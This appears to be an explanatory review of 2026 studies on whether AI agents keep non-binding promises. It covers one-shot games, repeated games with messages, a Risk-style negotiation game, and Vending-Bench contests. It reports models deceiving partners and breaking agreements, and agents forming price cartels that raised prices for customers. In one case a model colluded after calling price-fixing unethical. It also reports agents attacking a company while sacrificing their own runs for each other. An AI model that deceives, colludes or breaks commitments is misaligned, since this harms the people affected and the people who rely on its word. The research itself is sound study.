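There is some evidence that AI agents make sacrifices for each other. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports on the 2026 incidents in which OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. Some agents ended their own runs to obtain information for others, although this seemed irrational for them individually. But the agents shared a goal, so this doesn't show that they would have done the same if their goals had conflicted. The repeated games in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's study are a closer test of that. Every agent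 ran on the same model, Kimi-K2, and those instructed to deceive still tried to exploit the rest.

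## Do current AI agents keep their promises?

Two AI agents that meet for the first time may have only messages about what each intends to do, with no contract, deposit or readable code to rely on. In theory these messages are cheap talk, and an agent that would gain by breaking its word has no reason to keep it. But language models learn from human writing, and people often keep promises that nobody enforces, so theory alone can't predict how the models will behave. Experimental results vary widely. In one experiment, models contradicted an announced action in 57% of scenarios, while in another they kept about 70% of the agreements they had negotiated.

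### Announcements in one-shot games

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six games with three to five players. Before each decision, a model read the rules, an action it had supposedly announced, and the other players' announcements. It then chose its real action in private. Nothing enforced the announcements, the game ended after one move, and the instructions told the model to maximise its payout.

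The models departed from the announced action in 56.6% of scenarios. Shi and colleagues call every departure a lie, but some departures helped everyone. In one game, three fishermen share a lake and can each catch up to 5 fish. If they catch more than 9 in total, the lake collapses and nobody gets anything. If the model announces a catch of 2, the others announce 4 each, and all three keep their word, the total is 10 and the lake collapses. By catching 1 fish instead, the model saves the lake and everyone is better off.

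Shi and colleagues therefore sorted departures by who gains from them, assuming the other players do as they announced. The last column shows how often the models made each kind of departure when the scenario allowed it.

| Kind of departure | Agent's own payoff | Result for the group | How often models made it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Win-win | Higher | No worse | 72.9% |
| Selfish | Higher | Worse | 38.4% |
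| Altruistic | No higher | Better | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | No higher | No better | 19.3% |

Selfish departures from a promise are the kind closest to defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They were common in the public goods game, where an agent earns most by contributing nothing to the common fund. When three players could each contribute up to 5 tokens, four of the nine models broke every promise to contribute, while Qwen3-30B kept all of them.

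| Model | Departed from announcement, all games | Departed in public goods, three players | Departures that the model's explanation did not acknowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.2% | 83% | 42% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.7% | 83% | 85% |
| GPT-5 | 63.9% | 83% | 47% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 58.9% | 41% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 56.6% | 42% | 29% |
| Qwen3-235B | 56.6% | 83% | 21% |
| GPT-5-nano | 55.5% | 50% | 89% |
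| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 54.0% | 36% | 56% |
| Qwen3-30B | 29.4% | 0% | 70% |

Each model received every possible announcement equally often, so an agent that ignored its announcements would contradict half of them in the three games with two actions and five sixths in the three games with six actions. Its average rate would be 66.7%, the same as GPT-5-mini's. The nine models averaged 56.6%, which is much closer to 66.7% than to zero, so the announcements had only a modest influence on what most models did.

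Models with the same overall rate can also behave differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B each departed from 56.6% of their announcements, but Qwen3-235B broke every promise to contribute to the three-player public fund, while Claude broke about half.

### Did the models know they were breaking a promise?

Shi and colleagues used another model, GPT-5.1, to rate how far the explanation for each of the 20,428 departures showed awareness of breaking a promise. In 54% of cases, the explanation either ignored the announcement or mentioned it without acknowledging the change. They conclude that the main problem is unreflective pursuit of payoff rather than deliberate deception, and that this holds for most of the models. However, unacknowledged departures were the majority for only four of the nine models, so the counts give weaker support to the claim about most models. Claude Sonnet 4.5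 acknowledged about 71% of its departures. One of its explanations included the statement "there's no enforcement mechanism for announcements in the rules".

The explanations are also weak evidence of why a model made a choice. The prompt asked for brief reasoning, and some companies filter the reasoning that their models display. In one case, Qwen3-30B argued in its explanation for keeping its promise to catch no fish, but chose to catch 5. In another, Claude said it had announced a catch of zero to encourage the others to catch more, but the researchers had written that announcement.

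The study's main limitation is that the models never chose what to promise. Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements so that every model would face the same opportunities. They expect that models that break assigned promises would probably break their own too, but this doesn't follow. A model that chose its own announcement might announce only what it meant to do, or whatever would mislead the others most. Many of the assigned announcements were also poor plans that no sensible player would have chosen.

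The results may apply more directly to agents that inherit promises, such as an instance of a model that takes over a negotiation from another. The study suggests that the new instance may disregard commitments already in the record unless its instructions require it to honour them.

### Messages in repeated games

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, let agents write their own messages. They ran 19,200 pairs of agents on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Each pair played one of four games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard payoffs, for ten rounds without knowing when the game would end. In half of the pairs, each agent sent the other a short, one-sentence message before every round.

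Agents changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. This measures persistence, which doesn't necessarily reflect honesty. An agent that promised to cooperate and then defected in all ten rounds would count as perfectly persistent.

Much of the improvement came from two models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Granite 3.3 8B, that behaved oddly without messages. They switched actions more than 90% of the time, and most of their agents alternated every round, even in a game where one action is always better. Messages reduced switching by 83 percentage points for Qwen and 74 for Granite, but by only 15 for Gemma 2 9B and 8 for Falcon 3 7B.

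Still, the agents mostly settled on cooperation. These are the results for the Prisoner's Dilemma:

| | Without messages | With messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents that cooperated | 58.6% | 82.1% |
| Rounds in which both cooperated | 42.2% | 72.3% |
| Rounds in which both defected | 25.1% | 8.2% |
| Average payoff per round | 2.34 | 2.74 |

Cooperation rose for all four models (from 70% to 80% for Falcon and from 44% to 91% for Qwen), even though the instructions told agents to maximise their own score and warned them that messages were not binding. However, the instructions also told agents not to disclose their planned actions, so the messages were not supposed to be promises, and the study can't show whether the agents would have kept any.

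Some of the effect may not have depended on the messages' content. Lorè and colleagues replayed recorded games with different text before each decision and calculated how likely the model was to switch. For Qwen, a real message from the partner reduced expected switching by 12.9 points, but irrelevant sentences such as "The sky is blue" reduced it by 7.4 points. For Falcon, the irrelevant text had about the same effect as a real message. When the researchers presented the same irrelevant text as a message from the partner, switching increased in all four models compared with no message.

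The effect of the partner's message also depended on the partner's last action. In another replay, the researchers varied that action and whether the message was about mutual benefit or the partner's own score. After the action that means cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a selfish message made Gemma 12 points more likely to switch than a message about mutual benefit did. After the other action, the selfish message made Gemma 24 points less likely to switch. These agents therefore used the partner's recent behaviour to interpret its messages, which a model in a one-shot game cannot do.

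### Agreements in a game of conquest

A direct test of promise-keeping needs agents that negotiate their own agreements and then have chances to break them. In *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built such a test from a simplified version of the board game Risk. Four players move troops around a map of 12 territories. Each has a secret goal of controlling two regions, and the first to achieve it wins. Once per turn, a player can open a private conversation with an opponent and make a non-binding agreement, for example not to attack or to send troops.

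Players see only the territories they hold or border, and the actions they take or are targeted by. A player can therefore betray one partner without the others finding out, so a bad reputation may spread slowly or not at all.

In 82 games, one human played against three AI agents. O'Neill and colleagues then replayed the same starting positions with four AI agents, drawn from six Gemini, Grok and GPT models.

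| Player | Agreements kept | Negotiations in which the player deceived | Games won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average AI agent | 70.2% | 20.2% | 22.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.7% | 31.2% | 44.6% |
| Humans | 65.4% | Not measured | 41.5% |

The paper's abstract describes humans as significantly less reliable than AI agents, but the results support this only for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The difference between humans and the average AI agent could easily be due to chance.

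Gemini 3.1 Pro kept more agreements than the average agent but also deceived its partners more often. O'Neill and colleagues inferred deception from the agents' private reasoning, and it includes more than broken promises. In one game, a player named Yellow hid from another, Blue, that their goals conflicted. An agent can do this and still honour an agreement not to attack, so keeping agreements does not prove honesty.

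A partner also can't infer much from an average of 70% about whether an agent will keep the agreement that matters most. In this example, Yellow relied on Blue's support, then won the game by betraying Blue on the final turn.

In a larger set of 162 games, O'Neill and colleagues told some agents to deceive when necessary. The share of negotiations involving deception rose from 21% to 83%, and the share of agreements kept fell from 71% to 62%. The agents given this instruction won 32.7% of their games, compared with 22.2% for the others.

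Honest methods may work almost as well as deception. Agents told to bargain harder won 30.9% of their games, as did agents told to seek more military support. Both groups and the deceptive agents played against ordinary AI agents, which reached a deal in about 94% of negotiations and often accepted the first offer. Deception might work less well against opponents that were harder to persuade.

Agents also kept more agreements, 77% instead of 71%, when told to deal with only one partner. The theory of repeated games predicts this, since an agent with one partner has more to lose by betraying it. But being told to stick with one partner may itself have encouraged loyalty.

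### Price agreements between vending machines

Agents have also made and broken agreements in simulated businesses. Andon Labs' Vending-Bench gives a model $500 and a simulated year to run a vending-machine business. In a version called Arena, several models compete and can email, trade with and pay one another. According to TechFeed, the agents in a July 2026 contest knew that their competitors were AIs but not which models they were.

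In a contest TechCrunch described, as quoted by Reece (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 each bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14.

Cutting the price by one cent can be very profitable. Suppose 90 customers buy one drink each and always choose the cheapest machine. At $2.15, each agent serves 30 customers and earns $19.50. At $2.14, Sol serves all 90 and earns $57.60. Since prices are public, the others can quickly detect this kind of breach and respond, but the agent that moves first keeps what it has already earned.

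Opus 5 broke 11 agreements in the contest, Sol broke two and Kimi broke one, according to Vending Times (2026). These are counts rather than rates, and an agent that makes more agreements has more chances to break one. It is unclear whether Opus 5 also earned the most. Vending Times reports that it finished first with an average of $11,182, but TechFeed attributes that figure to a separate test in which Opus 5 ran its business without competitors. In TechFeed's account of the contest, Sol came first with about $7,400, followed by Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi with about $3,200.

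Andon Labs' posts show that behaviour varies between models from the same developer. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, tested in May, still joined price cartels, but less than earlier models did. According to TechFeed, Anthropic said in July that Opus 4.8's successor, Opus 5, had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. The broken agreements are consistent with that claim, because a model can have a low rate across many tests and a high one in a competitive simulation. But they suggest that a general honesty score is a poor guide to how a model will treat its business rivals.

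A model may also break its own stated principles. In *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, Claude Fable 5 at first rejected price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, it considered proposing a pricing agreement that could pass as "market stabilization", and then colluded. Fable 5 started every cartel in the first five runs, though Andon Labs treats five runs as a small sample.

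An agent that refuses to fix prices behaves better than one that agrees to and keeps its word, so it would be a mistake to score these agents only by how many agreements they keep. If all three had honoured the $2.15 minimum, customers would have had no cheaper machine to turn to. In an earlier contest that Futurism describes, Claude formed a cartel and the price of bottled water rose to $3. As in the *CoopEval* pricing game, the sellers succeeded at the expense of people outside the game.

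### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Shi and colleagues counted departures from announcements that the models had not written, Lorè and colleagues counted changes of action, and O'Neill and colleagues counted agreements that the players had negotiated and then honoured. A model could do well on one measure and badly on another.

The first two studies both told agents to maximise payoff, so that instruction doesn't explain the difference between them, though it probably made promises less binding in both. Competitive pressure may have had a similar effect in Vending-Bench. According to the page *Andon Labs*, which summarises Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, the instructions for an earlier Arena test included a threat to shut down less profitable agents. None of these experiments shows how often agents would keep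 their word if they were told to honour agreements even when that lowered their payoff, as a firm might tell its negotiators.

Whether the agents will meet again also matters, but repetition alone may not be enough. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) tested this with Gemini Pro and no messages. In one game, two agents bid for shares of a resource worth 2 to each of them. Each receives a share in proportion to its bid and pays what it bid. If both bid 0.5, each gets half and earns 0.5, and neither can gain by changing its bid alone. If both bid 0.1, each earns 0.9. But an agent whose opponent bids 0.1 can earn about 1.2 by bidding 0.35, so each has an incentive to defect.

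Agents prompted to maximise only their current-round payoff moved towards bids of 0.5. Those prompted to maximise their total over many rounds changed their bids slowly, and the result depended on their starting bids. Agents reached the low bids reliably only when the prompt included an explanation of the benefit of bidding low together and advice to match cooperation and punish exploitation. This is good evidence that a model can carry out a cooperative strategy, but weaker evidence that it would find one unaided.

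In groups of more than two, cooperation also depended on what the agents could see. Agents that saw every individual bid came close to the best joint result, but agents that saw only the total did not. Those agents could not tell whom to punish, as in large public goods groups. Yao and colleagues also found that agents gave less weight to cooperation as the last round approached. The agents in Lorè and colleagues' study did not know when their game would end, which may have helped them keep cooperating.

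The evidence on model size is mixed. In Shi and colleagues' study, the larger Qwen model departed from its announcements almost twice as often as the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini did so slightly more often than GPT-5. In *Cooperate to Compete*, one of the strongest models kept more agreements than the average agent. More capable models may be better at noticing both when keeping a promise would hurt them and when a partner is worth keeping.

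The exact percentages are therefore unlikely to hold for newer models. Messages may have less effect on models that don't alternate between actions, and a developer can change how a model treats agreements from one version to the next. But the vending-machine contest shows that some models from mid-2026 would still propose an agreement and break it at once. An agent's partners would need to test the version they are dealing with, under the instructions it will have, and test it again when either changes.
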